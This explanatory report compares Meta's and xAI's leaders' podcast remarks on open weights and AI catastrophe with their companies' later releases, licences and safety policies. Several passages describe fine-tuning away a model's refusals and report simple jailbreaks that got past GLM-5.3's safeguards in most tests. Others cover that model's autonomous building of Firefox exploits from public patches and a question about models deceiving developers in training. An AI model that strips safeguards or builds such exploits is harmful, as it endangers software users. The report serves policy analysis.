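# What Meta's and xAI's leaders said on podcasts about open weights and AI risk, and what their companies then did

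## Open weights, the two companies and the interviews

Open weights are the numbers an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns in training, which its developer has put online for anyone to download. People in AI policy have long disagreed about whether the makers of the most capable models should publish them. Publication spreads a powerful technology beyond a few companies, but it also gives people who mean harm access to it. Three of the best-known voices in the dispute are Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta; Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until the end of 2025; and Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI. In podcast interviews between 2019 and 2026, they gave their views on open weights and on how likely AI is to cause disaster. Over the same period, their companies published some models, withheld others and wrote policies on dangerous capabilities, so the leaders' statements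 can be compared with what their companies did.

### What publishing weights allows

A language model predicts the next word in a sequence and repeats this step to produce a text. Its predictions depend on billions of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers gradually, over trillions of words, until the predictions are good. The result is a very large file of numbers and a fairly small program that runs it. Muse Spark Open, whose weights Meta published in October 2026, has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them at each step, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Two Apple desktop computers with a terabyte of memory between them can hold the whole model.

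Many companies keep the file to themselves. Users of these closed models send requests to the maker's servers, so the maker can log requests, cut off a customer or quickly swap in a corrected version. Once the file is public, anyone can download, inspect and modify it, as Fortune (2026) explained when Meta promised to open a Muse model. They can also run it in private. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* page for developers, Meta cannot see the inputs or outputs of a downloaded copy of Llama, its earlier family of open models.

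Anyone who has a model's weights can also train it further, which is called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can add a skill or a language, but it can also remove the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. In *Mark Zuckerberg*, an interview from April 2024, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised this with Zuckerberg, using the example of someone trying to grow smallpox. Zuckerberg agreed that some people acting in bad faith would "try to strip out all the bad stuff", though he thought most would use the model as it came.

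Nobody can take published weights back. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) lets Meta end the licence of a user who breaks it, and the user must then delete the files. Meta can enforce this to some extent against an identifiable company but hardly at all against an anonymous user, because it cannot see the use and the licence lets recipients pass copies on. Meta no longer offers Llama 3.1 70B through its own download page and steers developers to a newer replacement, but the copies people already had work as before. If a model had a dangerous flaw, its maker could publish a repaired version but could not make anyone switch to it.

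Cost partly limits who can run Muse Spark Open, since few people own machines that can handle a model that big. But hosting companies such as Together AI and Fireworks offered access to it from the day of release. Those companies can at least watch for abuse, which they can't do when people run the model on their own computers.

### Why open weights are not quite open source

Zuckerberg, LeCun and Musk usually say "open source" when they mean open weights. The phrase comes from software, where it means that people may read a program's source code, change it, rebuild the program and use it for any purpose. Weights are numbers rather than instructions, so people look for faults more by experimenting than by reading. People also can't rebuild a model from its weights alone, which would require the training code and the training data. The software vendor IntuitionLabs notes in its definition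 of "open-weight" that a release can qualify without the training code.

Meta discloses little about its training data. The *Meta Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a Stanford University centre that grades AI developers on openness, reproduces Meta's description of its sources. They are publicly available data, licensed data, and information from Meta's own products, including public Instagram and Facebook posts and people's conversations with its Meta AI assistant. This description is too general for an outsider to reconstruct the dataset.

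The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit, maintains the standard definition of open source and approves licences that meet it. OSAI Index's *Llama 4* entry, part of a public comparison of how open AI models are, applies a demanding version of that standard, in which approved licences must cover the entire project, including data sources and training code. Meta's Llama licence is not an approved one. Meta seems to know this, because when its own FAQ page addresses whether Llama models are open source, the company doesn't say "yes" and instead refers to "a bespoke commercial license".

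That licence lets anyone who accepts it use, copy, alter and redistribute Llama 4 worldwide, free of charge. Its most famous condition applies to companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the calendar month before Llama 4 came out. They must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta may refuse at its sole discretion. Only that month counts, so a start-up that grows past 700 million afterwards keeps its rights.

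Only a handful of companies are that large, and several of them compete with Meta. The clause first appeared with Llama 2 in July 2023, when Fortune (2023) described it as a move to lock out rivals and found it at odds with the altruistic tone of the launch. Meta has kept it through several versions, including in the *Llama 3.2 Community License*. The clause does not limit Meta, which is itself a very large company, though one could defend it as a check on the others, which hardly need free models.

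The naming rules cover two cases:

- A company that builds a product on Llama must prominently display "Built with Llama". Meta's guidance is strict about "prominently": a mention on the last page of a four-page article is not enough.
- A company that uses Llama's output to train a different model, and then distributes that model, must begin its name with "Llama", even if the new model contains none of Llama's weights. The licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 had banned such training outright, and Meta began to allow it with Llama 3.1.

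The licence incorporates a separate use policy with limits that no approved open-source licence could contain, because the Open Source Initiative's definition forbids discrimination against groups of people or fields of work. For example, an electricity company may not use Llama to manage its grid. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* also denies individuals and companies based in the European Union the rights to multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, though they may still use products that others have built on those models.

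Meta no longer uses only Llama's terms. In August 2026 it released its small model Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2*. Apache 2.0 is a standard open-source licence with no limit on the number of users. For the much larger Muse Spark Open, Meta wrote a new licence with "limited commercial terms" that let "many developers" use the model for free, which implies that some must pay or ask permission. Meta has therefore used "open" for quite different terms within three months.

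### Meta, xAI and who decides

Meta's AI work has passed through three organisations. The oldest, FAIR, was set up in 2013 as Facebook AI Research. Zuckerberg told Patel that he conceived of it as a research group, not a product. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Meta started a second group, for generative AI, to build large models and put them into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. At first the company doubted that social products needed anything like general intelligence. It did not prioritise coding for Llama 2 because it thought people would not ask WhatsApp many coding questions, but it then found that training on code made a model reason better about other things too. By 2024 Zuckerberg had concluded that Meta had to aim for general intelligence.

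Meta formed the third organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, in mid-2025, after Llama 4 had disappointed and critics had alleged that its training data contained benchmark answers. According to *Life After Llama*, a DeepLearning.AI article, Meta then paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of the data company Scale AI, made Scale's cofounder Alexandr Wang its chief AI officer, and offered recruits pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The new labs released their first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 as a closed model. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it a clean break from the Llama line.

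Zuckerberg, who founded Facebook in 2004, is chief executive and chairman of Meta, and his special class of shares gives him a majority of the votes, so he can decide what Meta publishes. In the 2024 interview, he said he had not committed to releasing everything and would stop if some qualitative change in capability made release irresponsible.

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for helping to develop modern neural networks. He was FAIR's founding director and later Meta's chief AI scientist, with great influence over research and a large public following. But he did not run the generative AI group that built the later Llama models, and he could not overrule Zuckerberg on what to release. He left at the end of 2025 to start his own company.

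Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018. In 2023 he started xAI, whose main product is the chatbot Grok. xAI acquired X, the social network formerly called Twitter, effective 28 March 2025, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI effective 2 February 2026. Both dates come from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for its public share sale, which treats the mergers as deals between companies already under common control. In May 2026 Musk announced that xAI would stop being a separate company. It took the name SpaceXAI about five months after SpaceX acquired it, as reported in ProPakistani's *Elon Musk’s xAI Officially Rebrands as SpaceXAI* (2026).

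Musk kept control through all of this. SpaceX projected in its June 2026 filing that he would hold about 82.4 percent of the votes after the share sale, mostly through shares that carry ten votes each, and would be able to elect the whole board. So if Musk's or Zuckerberg's company acts contrary to what he says, he cannot plausibly blame a board that outvoted him, whereas LeCun can fairly say that the decision was not his.

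### The interviews

Most of the statements discussed here come from two podcasts, one hosted by Lex Fridman and the other by Patel. Fridman is a computer scientist who interviews many AI researchers and executives. Patel covers similar topics but asks more about technical and economic detail.

| Date | Guest | Host | What was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | Musk | Fridman | xAI does not yet exist |
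| November 2019 | Musk | Fridman | xAI does not yet exist |
| December 2021 | Musk | Fridman | xAI does not yet exist |
| November 2023 | Musk | Fridman | xAI has just announced Grok |
| March 2024 | LeCun | Fridman | Llama 2 is Meta's current open model |
| April 2024 | Zuckerberg | Patel | Llama 3 comes out the same day |
| August 2024 | Musk, with staff of his brain-implant company Neuralink | Fridman | xAI is a year old |
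| April 2025 | Zuckerberg | Patel | The first two Llama 4 models are out |
| February 2026 | Musk | Patel | SpaceX acquires xAI |

The dates affect how much weight a remark deserves. Musk had no AI laboratory to promote in 2019 or 2021, though Tesla, his car company, was already selling driver-assistance software. Zuckerberg's interviews were partly publicity. The first came out with Llama 3, whose licence (Meta, 2024) is dated 18 April 2024, and the second with a new Meta AI app. Length is a poor guide to substance here, since the August 2024 episode runs for more than eight and a half hours but Fridman's outline shows only a little over two minutes on xAI.

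Patel's site labels the 2024 Zuckerberg transcript "human edited". Fridman warns that *Transcript for Elon Musk*, from the November 2023 episode, may contain errors, and it does. For example, Musk appears to call China "not inquisitive" in a passage about invading other countries, where he must have said "acquisitive". A single word in a transcript is therefore weak evidence of what the speaker said.

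### Turning statements into predictions

It is easy to pick a quotation that makes any of these men look prophetic or dishonest. A fairer method is to restate each remark as a prediction about what the speaker's company will do, and then to put three questions to it:

1. Was the prediction specific enough to fail?
2. What did the company do afterwards?
3. Would some other motive, such as profit or rivalry, have predicted the same thing?

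Speaking about Llama 4 in April 2025, Zuckerberg told Patel, "We build what we want, and then we open-source it" (*Mark Zuckerberg*, the second interview under that title). As a prediction, this most naturally means that when Meta builds a strong model for its own products, it will publish the weights. A single closed flagship would count against that, and a year later Muse Spark was one. Meta did publish the weights of a later version in October 2026, so a looser prediction, that Meta publishes eventually, fits the record better. A pledge merely to act responsibly would have been much harder to test, since almost any release, or refusal to release, can pass for responsible.

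Meta earns its money from advertising, so in 2025 it had little to lose by giving models away. Even a company with no principles about openness might have published Llama 4. The releases therefore fit Zuckerberg's stated beliefs but are weak evidence that he holds them. Cases where a leader's beliefs conflict with the company's interests are better evidence.

A failed prediction doesn't prove bad faith either. People change their minds, and "we open-source it" described a habit without promising to continue it. Remarks about catastrophe are even harder to test, because a probability of disaster doesn't by itself imply any particular decision. Forecasting xAI's behavior from Musk's odds requires another assumption, for instance that a man who thinks AI may well kill everyone will spend more on safety than his competitors do, and Musk could reject that assumption without changing his odds.

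## Zuckerberg's 2024 condition for ending open releases

Zuckerberg has rarely said when Meta would stop publishing weights. He came closest in April 2024, when Patel interviewed him on the day Llama 3 came out. Zuckerberg said that nobody could predict where AI was heading, so nobody should be dogmatic about how to develop it, and Meta would consider each release separately. He strongly favoured open source but had not committed to releasing everything. He said Meta would not open a model if there was "some qualitative change in what the thing is capable of" and Meta felt that opening it would be irresponsible.

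Zuckerberg's 2024 condition requires Meta to withhold a model only if the model has changed in kind and Meta thinks publishing it would be irresponsible. He did not promise to publish every other model, so Meta could keep a harmless one closed without going back on his word. Because the second requirement depends on Meta's own view, Meta would strictly break the condition only by publishing a model it privately considered too dangerous to publish. Outsiders would learn of that from a leak or a lawsuit, if at all.

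### The missing example

Patel asked what Meta might see while training Llama 4 or Llama 5 that would make it unsure about opening the model. Zuckerberg said this was hard to answer in the abstract and gave no example. He said that any product can behave badly, and that this is acceptable as long as its maker can mitigate the behaviour. For instance, Meta had spent a lot of time making sure that Llama 2 did not help people commit violent acts. So the question for him was more "what things would we not be able to mitigate" than how a model might behave.

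That is a different test from looking for a new capability in the model itself, because the harm left over after mitigation also depends on everything the maker has put around the model. Zuckerberg compared it to social media, where Meta sorts harmful behavior into 18 or 19 categories and has built AI systems to detect it. He expected a similar taxonomy for language models in time. The comparison suits a closed model quite well. Meta can check Facebook posts because they pass through its servers, and it can change a filter when people find a way around it. It can't do either for a copy of Llama on somebody else's computer.

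Patel raised this problem with his smallpox question. He said he would be disappointed in a future where only a few people had access to AI, but he asked what would still count as a mitigation once anyone could fine-tune the safeguards away. He thought the models of 2024 were very far from dangerous in this way and closer to a Google search, but he had in mind a model that could look at a Petri dish, explain why the sample didn't grow and suggest what to change. Zuckerberg answered, "That's true," and agreed that it was an issue. He then turned to the danger of one institution having much stronger AI than everyone else, which is central to his case that openness is safer.

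His concession implies, though neither man said so, that refusals don't mitigate harm from people acting in bad faith, because those people can strip the refusals out. A model that could coach someone through growing smallpox could therefore cause harm that Meta could not mitigate after publication, however firmly the official version refused to help. By Zuckerberg's own test, Meta should keep such a model closed. For open weights, then, the test depends on what the model is able to do, and the example Patel wanted had already come up in the conversation.

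Some mitigations might hold up better after a model's weights are released. When Patel pressed him on bioweapons a few minutes later, Zuckerberg said developers can try not to train certain knowledge into a model. This is harder to reverse than training the model to refuse, since an attacker has to find the missing knowledge and teach it to the model. But he offered it as a general possibility and didn't say whether Meta had done it for Llama 3.

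Safety tests would also have to change. Later in the interview, Patel said he hoped future models would get evaluations in which the testers can fine-tune the model themselves, "unlike in this case". Zuckerberg did not dispute the implication that Llama 3's testers had not done this. A test of the model as shipped measures what an ordinary user will get from it, but someone looking for help with smallpox would fine-tune it first, so the testers need to do the same.

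### Deception, and the request for a framework

Patel also asked whether Zuckerberg would worry about billions of copies of Llama 4 out in the world if it had lied to its developers during training because it thought they weren't noticing. Zuckerberg said that Meta was mostly seeing hallucination at the time, in which a model states falsehoods without any evident purpose, and he wondered how one would tell that apart from deliberate deception. It's a fair question, because a false answer looks the same whatever produced it. Researchers need other evidence, such as whether the model behaves differently when it seems to be unobserved. But that is a reason to design such tests before a release, and Zuckerberg instead moved from deception by models to the deception he worried about most, which was people using AI to make misinformation and spread it through Meta's networks. He talked at some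 length about governments that interfere in elections and adapt to every technique Meta blocks.

Zuckerberg described a process in which Meta would look at what it and outside researchers observed in a model, work out what it could mitigate, and then decide whether to open it. He was optimistic that Meta could open its models for the foreseeable future. Outside scrutiny is a real benefit of open weights, but most outsiders can study Llama 4 only after Meta has published it and can no longer take it back. Their findings come too late to inform that release, though they could still help with the decision about Llama 5.

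Near the end of the interview, Patel said he wished Meta would write a framework like those of other AI companies, which named concrete warning signs and ruled out an open release, or perhaps any deployment, if they appeared. Meta would then be ready, he said, and the public would know what to expect. Zuckerberg called this a fair point about existential risk, but said Meta was concentrating on the harms it could already see, such as models that help people commit violence or fraud. He said existential risks were perhaps more interesting intellectually, but he didn't want to shortchange the everyday harms. Patel replied that Meta was big enough to handle both.

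Patel had the stronger argument. Meta could write down what would stop a release without taking anyone away from fighting fraud, and it did later write a framework. In the same reply, Zuckerberg guessed that mundane harms would be the ones that mattered for the current models, for the next generation and "maybe even the generation after that", which would mean Llama 4 and perhaps Llama 5. In The Verge's *Q&A*, from the same week, he said that nothing Meta or its rivals would be working on over the next year came close to posing an existential risk. The simplest explanation of why he hadn't worked out what would trigger his condition may be that he didn't expect to need it soon.

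Zuckerberg came closest to giving an example in his conversation with The Verge. Asked whether Meta might close a model if that was what it took to win, he said Meta leaned toward opening everything but could not decide about a particular model until it had finished training and gone through Meta's safety processes. He then volunteered that Meta might not open image generation, because he wasn't sure that releasing it in an election year would be a net positive. This was a concern about a specific capability, and it had nothing to do with a qualitative leap in AI. If Meta would withhold an image generator because of an election, its working threshold was lower than the one he gave Patel.

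### The economic condition

To separate the question of cost from safety, Patel asked Zuckerberg whether he would open a model that cost Meta $10 billion if it were totally safe. Zuckerberg replied, "As long as it's helping us then yeah."

Zuckerberg said Meta tends to open its infrastructure but keep products such as Instagram closed. His favourite precedent was the Open Compute Project, through which Meta published its server, network switch and data centre designs. Much of the industry adopted them, suppliers produced the parts in larger volumes, prices fell, and Meta saved billions of dollars. He hoped open models would bring similar savings. If Meta spends $100 billion on AI over time and outsiders find a way to run models 10 percent more cheaply, it would save $10 billion, as much as the model in Patel's hypothetical cost. The saving would fall to $2 billion if Meta spent only $20 billion.

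Meta would train the model for its own products whether or not it published the weights, so the training cost is not quite the right thing to weigh against those savings. By publishing, Meta gives up the advantage of being the only company that has the model. Zuckerberg thought this advantage was small as long as rivals had competitive models. He made the same argument in a 2024 blog post, quoted in Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?*, where he wrote that opening a model "isn't giving away a massive advantage over the next best models". The argument gets weaker if Meta pulls clearly ahead, since it would then have a large advantage to give away. Taken as a prediction, it implies that Meta will publish its models unless it is in the lead, in which case it will hesitate.

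Zuckerberg told Patel that the case for open releases could change if the model became "more of the product itself". He said a company that opened such a model would be commoditising itself, meaning that people could get what it sells cheaply anywhere. He called this a trickier calculation and did not say what the answer would be. From what he could see, Meta wasn't in that position. It had deals with the large cloud companies that offered Llama 2, but he didn't know how significant the fees would become and said they weren't the main point.

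A few minutes earlier, Zuckerberg had said that Romans before the emperor Augustus understood peace as a short rest until the next enemy attacked. He thought investors saw Meta's open releases in much the same way, as a temporary phase before the company made everything proprietary, and he attributed this to a lack of imagination. But his remark about the model becoming the product describes how those investors could turn out to be right.

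Both conditions had already appeared in a single sentence that January. Zuckerberg had just announced a plan to build general intelligence and "open source it responsibly", as VentureBeat reported. In a remark quoted in Beebom's *Meta is Working to Achieve AGI*, he said Meta would generally lean toward open source as long as that "makes sense and is the safe and responsible thing to do". "Makes sense" can cover any commercial consideration, but a listener who notices only the second half of the sentence will hear only a pledge about safety.

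### What he had told Fridman in 2023

Zuckerberg had already expressed reservations before the Patel interview, when he talked to Fridman in June 2023. By then, Meta had offered the first Llama only to researchers, and the weights had leaked. He said Meta had put off deciding on a commercial release because it still had safety work to do, but he was confident that opening models did more good than harm at that stage. The largest Llama had 65 billion parameters, which he believed was about a tenth of what the biggest models from OpenAI and Google had. He expected the decision to become harder as AI approached superintelligence, meaning ability well beyond the human level. He had not decided what Meta would do then, although he saw a good argument that openness would still be right.

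Superintelligence is a higher and somewhat clearer bar than "some qualitative change". Zuckerberg also told Fridman that he thought people should be careful about autonomy more than intelligence. A computer virus isn't clever, but it spreads by itself and does a lot of damage. A very intelligent system might remain a tool, he suggested, much as the neocortex does the thinking for older and simpler parts of the brain. He wanted people to work out how to govern autonomy before they built systems that make many decisions on their own.

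This nearly answers the question Patel asked ten months later. Zuckerberg could have said that Meta would think twice about publishing a model that can copy itself to new machines and keep running without supervision. That would have followed from his views, and evaluators can test for those abilities. In the 2024 interview, he mentioned autonomy only in passing, when he said that Llama 2's bad answers did not make it an autonomous agent.

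Meta opened Llama 2 for research and commercial use on 18 July 2023 (Confino, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source*). In September, Zuckerberg told Fridman that Meta had red-teamed the model, or had people attack it to find harmful behaviour, and that the value of opening it was significantly greater than the risks (*Transcript for Mark Zuckerberg*). He expected a similar debate and more red-teaming for Llama 3, and hoped to open that too. So by the time he met Patel, Meta already had a procedure for deciding whether to open a model, but he had never said what result would lead Meta not to open one.

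### The April 2025 interview

When Zuckerberg came back to Patel's podcast in April 2025, neither of them mentioned the 2024 condition, though Zuckerberg had chances to raise it. Patel brought up the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over AI research and compresses years of progress into weeks or months. Zuckerberg found this "pretty compelling". He said Meta was building coding and research agents specifically to advance Llama, though he expected the supply of chips, power and buildings to slow progress. An AI that could take over AI research would clearly be a qualitative change in capability, but he didn't connect it with whether Meta would publish the weights.

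He also talked about Behemoth, a then-unreleased Llama 4 model with more than 2 trillion parameters, which he expected to be Meta's first model at roughly the frontier. He wondered how an average developer could use something so large.

Most of the conversation about open source concerned competition. Patel asked whether Llama's licence was too onerous. Zuckerberg said it was reasonable to make the largest companies talk to Meta first, and that Meta would reconsider if the terms drove people to other models. Patel then asked whether Meta could use other companies' open models if they were good enough. Zuckerberg was wary, saying that Android had started open and become more and more closed, and that some companies now publishing models might be doing so only because Meta did.

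Zuckerberg discussed safety twice. He recalled that people had once asked whether anyone could do open source in a "safe and trustworthy" way, and he spoke as though Meta's teams had done much of the work to answer that question. He also worried that models from China might write code with hidden vulnerabilities for a foreign intelligence service to exploit. He explained how developers could filter and test what they took from such a model when distilling it (training a smaller model to imitate it). In 2024 he had instead discussed the risks of weights that Meta might release.

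Meanwhile, Zuckerberg's business plans had moved closer to making the model itself the product. He told Patel that he expected Meta to offer a free assistant, funded by advertising, and a premium service for people who wanted much more computing power. He thought some customers might pay hundreds of thousands of dollars for software engineering agents. A company that sells access to a strong model has more reason to keep the weights private than one that shows advertisements beside a free chatbot. Zuckerberg did not draw this conclusion, and he said that Meta was building coding agents primarily for its own use.

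Zuckerberg raised safety again three months later, in a letter about superintelligence. According to Fortune (2025), he wrote that superintelligence would raise novel safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". Fortune linked this to the "wiggle room" he had left himself on a podcast the year before. He had expressed the same reservation to Fridman in 2023, so the letter wasn't a reversal. But the timing also fits a commercial explanation, because Meta had just spent heavily on rebuilding its AI organisation and had more to protect than in April. The letter alone doesn't show which reason weighed more. In September 2026 he was still keeping his options open, telling an interviewer, "It's not that everything we do is open source either", as quoted in The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*.

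### Keeping and breaking the conditions

Some imaginary cases show how much each condition rules out.

| What Meta might do | The 2024 condition | The economic condition |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a model after its own tests show real help with a bioweapon | Broken | Has no bearing |
| Withhold a model and publish the test results that worried it | Kept, and outsiders can check | Has no bearing |
| Withhold a model for safety reasons it doesn't explain | Perhaps kept, but outsiders can't tell | May be the real reason |
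| Withhold a harmless model and sell access to it | Has no bearing | Fits |
| Publish a harmless model that it also sells access to | Has no bearing | Fits only if Meta gains more than it gives away |

Even in the first case, Meta could insist that it felt the release was responsible. It would then have to explain which of its mitigations survive fine-tuning, which would be difficult after Zuckerberg's concession to Patel. The third case is the troublesome one because a company that closes a model to make money from it can truthfully add that the model is more capable than the last one and that it has concerns. The 2024 condition gives outsiders no way to distinguish such a commercial decision from real restraint.

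The economic condition is vague too. Almost anything can count as "helping us", from cheaper servers to easier recruitment, and Zuckerberg didn't say how small the help would have to be for Meta to stop open releases. Meta can't really break this condition either, because he described a calculation and didn't make a promise. But outsiders can see some of what goes into the calculation, including whether Meta charges for access to a model and roughly how the model compares with its rivals. This makes the economic condition the more useful of the two for predicting what Meta will do.

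The 2024 condition would be easier to apply if someone other than Meta's management judged whether it had been met. In the 2025 interview, Zuckerberg told Patel, speaking mainly of content moderation, that Meta had deferred too much to the media and government and needed to own its decisions. In August 2026, however, he offered to share decisions about model releases. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Meta's independent board will have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether releases meet them. If the board publishes the criteria, outsiders will be able to check releases against them instead of relying on what Meta feels. Otherwise, they will have to trust both the board and Meta.

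## Zuckerberg's arguments that open weights are safer

Zuckerberg's main answer to worries about misuse was that closed AI has dangers of its own. He told Patel in April 2024 that concentrated AI could be as dangerous as widespread AI. That July he made a fuller case in "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", a public letter released with Llama 3.1. He divided the harm AI might do into two kinds. Unintentional harm is harm nobody wanted, as when a model gives bad medical advice or, in more speculative cases, copies itself and pursues some goal at humanity's expense. Intentional harm comes from people who use a model to hurt others. He thought openness clearly reduced unintentional harm, because outsiders can examine the model, so most of the dispute is about intentional harm.

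Between the letter and his two interviews with Patel, Zuckerberg made five distinct arguments, and some of them undercut each other.

### Hardening software in the open

The first argument comes from computer security:

1. Software is full of security holes that nobody has found yet. Zuckerberg said that a hacker who travelled back a year or two, knowing which holes had since come to light, could get into pretty much any system.
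2. A very intelligent AI could probably find such holes by itself, which would give its owner a similar advantage.
3. Society copes with holes partly through open-source software. Many people inspect and attack it, and improvements then spread to banks, hospitals and governments instead of staying in one company's products.
4. So if AI is widely available and gets hardened step by step, everyone's systems should keep each other in check.

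The first two premises have held up well. Anthropic, which makes the closed Claude models, worked with Mozilla, and Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Mozilla's Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, almost a fifth as many high-severity bugs as it had fixed in all of 2025. Mozilla then got access to a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. In this case, the defenders had something close to the time traveller's advantage.

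Zuckerberg's argument is weak in the step from the third premise to the fourth, because the third is about open software that comes under attack and the fourth is about open AI models. Firefox is open source, but Mozilla hardened it with a closed model, Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic had given the model only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). So the hardening Zuckerberg hoped for did happen, but first with a closed model. His argument still has some force for everyone Anthropic didn't invite, since a small software project can download an open model without anyone's permission.

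The defenders' head start lasted about five months. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open model it had trained to find vulnerabilities. The non-profit research group Epoch AI then tested what an attacker could do with it. Mozilla publishes security fixes in Firefox's source code before it ships the update containing them, so an attacker who recognises a fix can work out the vulnerability and exploit it against people still using the old version. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, call the time between publishing a fix and shipping it the patch gap.

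*Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a test in which GLM-5.3 had to build a web page that would steal a file from the computer of anyone who opened it. The model received a Firefox release, a few simple tools and the information that was public at the time, and was told to look for fixes that had not yet shipped. It then worked without help and succeeded against all six Firefox releases that were current between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 of computing each.

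A Russian-language news report, *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), adds that each attack took 12 to 48 hours to develop. In every case the model also rediscovered an unpublished flaw that let it break out of the browser's isolated process, so the six successes are not fully independent. The same approach failed against Chrome, even after Epoch spent about $100,000.

Closed models can also turn patches into exploits. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, Mythos Preview built 8 working exploits from 18 Firefox patches, and 8 full attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code Microsoft keeps private. Those rates aren't directly comparable with Epoch's, because GLM-5.3 could pick whichever fixes in a release looked most useful. But they mean the patch gap would be dangerous even if nobody published weights. Anthropic can still cut off a user who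 abuses its model, which Z.ai can't do once someone has downloaded the weights.

Much then depends on how fast fixes reach people. Zuckerberg thought that with open-source software "the world can get upgraded together pretty quickly". In October 2026, two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70 percent of websites, tested this. An attacker could use them to run code on a server without logging in, according to reports collected in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026). The Next Web reported that researchers had found the flaws in audits with OpenAI and Google models. PHP's developers released fixes on 21 October, and *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes mass patching worldwide.

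But the first known attack attempt came on 17 October, four days before the fixes, Arghire reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026). He also wrote that mass activity began shortly after the patches came out, and that many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* sounds calmer, but both accounts can be true if most of the activity was unsuccessful probing. None of these reports links the attacks to an open model, so the episode bears on Zuckerberg's claim about patching but not on weights. It suggests that much of the world can upgrade within days when it has to, but that some upgrade too late and others never do. The software developer jyn argues similarly in *a year to fix security* that AI can now find and fix holes faster than a person can, and that the hard part is deploying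 the fixes.

Mozilla's Firefox 159 closed the security hole that GLM-5.3 had used. Z.ai can't fix the model in a comparable way because it can't recall the published weights.

### Flaws that outsiders find

Zuckerberg also argued that open models get more scrutiny. He wrote in the letter that open-source software has historically been more secure because so many people can examine it, and that anyone can test an open model. In the Patel interview, he gave this as part of his reason for opening Llama.

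GLM-5.3 is a fair example of the outside testing Zuckerberg had in mind. Within about a month of its release, both Anthropic and a US government centre that evaluates AI models had published assessments of its hacking ability. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells a competing closed product, so it has an interest in that result, but anyone with the hardware can repeat the test on GLM-5.3.

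However, some people look for flaws in order to exploit them. In June, hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easy it was to get the previous version, GLM-5.2, to help with hacking, a security consultant told Axios for *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Mozilla can fix a reported Firefox bug for everyone, but an open model's developer can't repair weak safeguards in copies already downloaded, so a report of them is at least as useful to attackers as to defenders.

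Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model in controlled conditions, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to stay registered for as long as they use the models most capable of cyberattacks, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes. Judging by Anthropic's figures, the two weeks of testing did not produce effective safeguards.

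### Weaker attackers and stronger defenders

Patel asked how, mechanically, the existence of open models would stop someone from causing mayhem with theirs. Zuckerberg answered that a person with a weaker AI will have less success against a system that a stronger AI protects. LeCun has made a similar argument. In the letter, Zuckerberg wrote that if everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and large institutions can keep small bad actors in check because they have far more computing power. He said Meta already does this on its social networks, where its larger AI systems catch people who use smaller ones.

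If both sides have the same weights, the defender's only advantage is having more computing power. Epoch's Firefox result counts against this version of the argument, because almost any criminal can afford $1,000, and a defender with a thousand times that budget still has to close every hole while the attacker needs only one. The failure against Chrome supports Zuckerberg's argument, since some targets do seem to be out of reach of an attacker with this model and a moderate budget, at least for now.

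The defender could also have a better model, in which case the gap between open and closed models matters. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several estimates of this gap. *How far behind are open models?* compares the two on 17 benchmarks, 8 of which have private questions.

| Estimate | What it measures | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
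| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 17 benchmarks | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |

The private tests are probably the better guide, since developers can train their models for questions they have seen. Four months is still a meaningful gap. Epoch AI puts the average gap at 8 points on its capability index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

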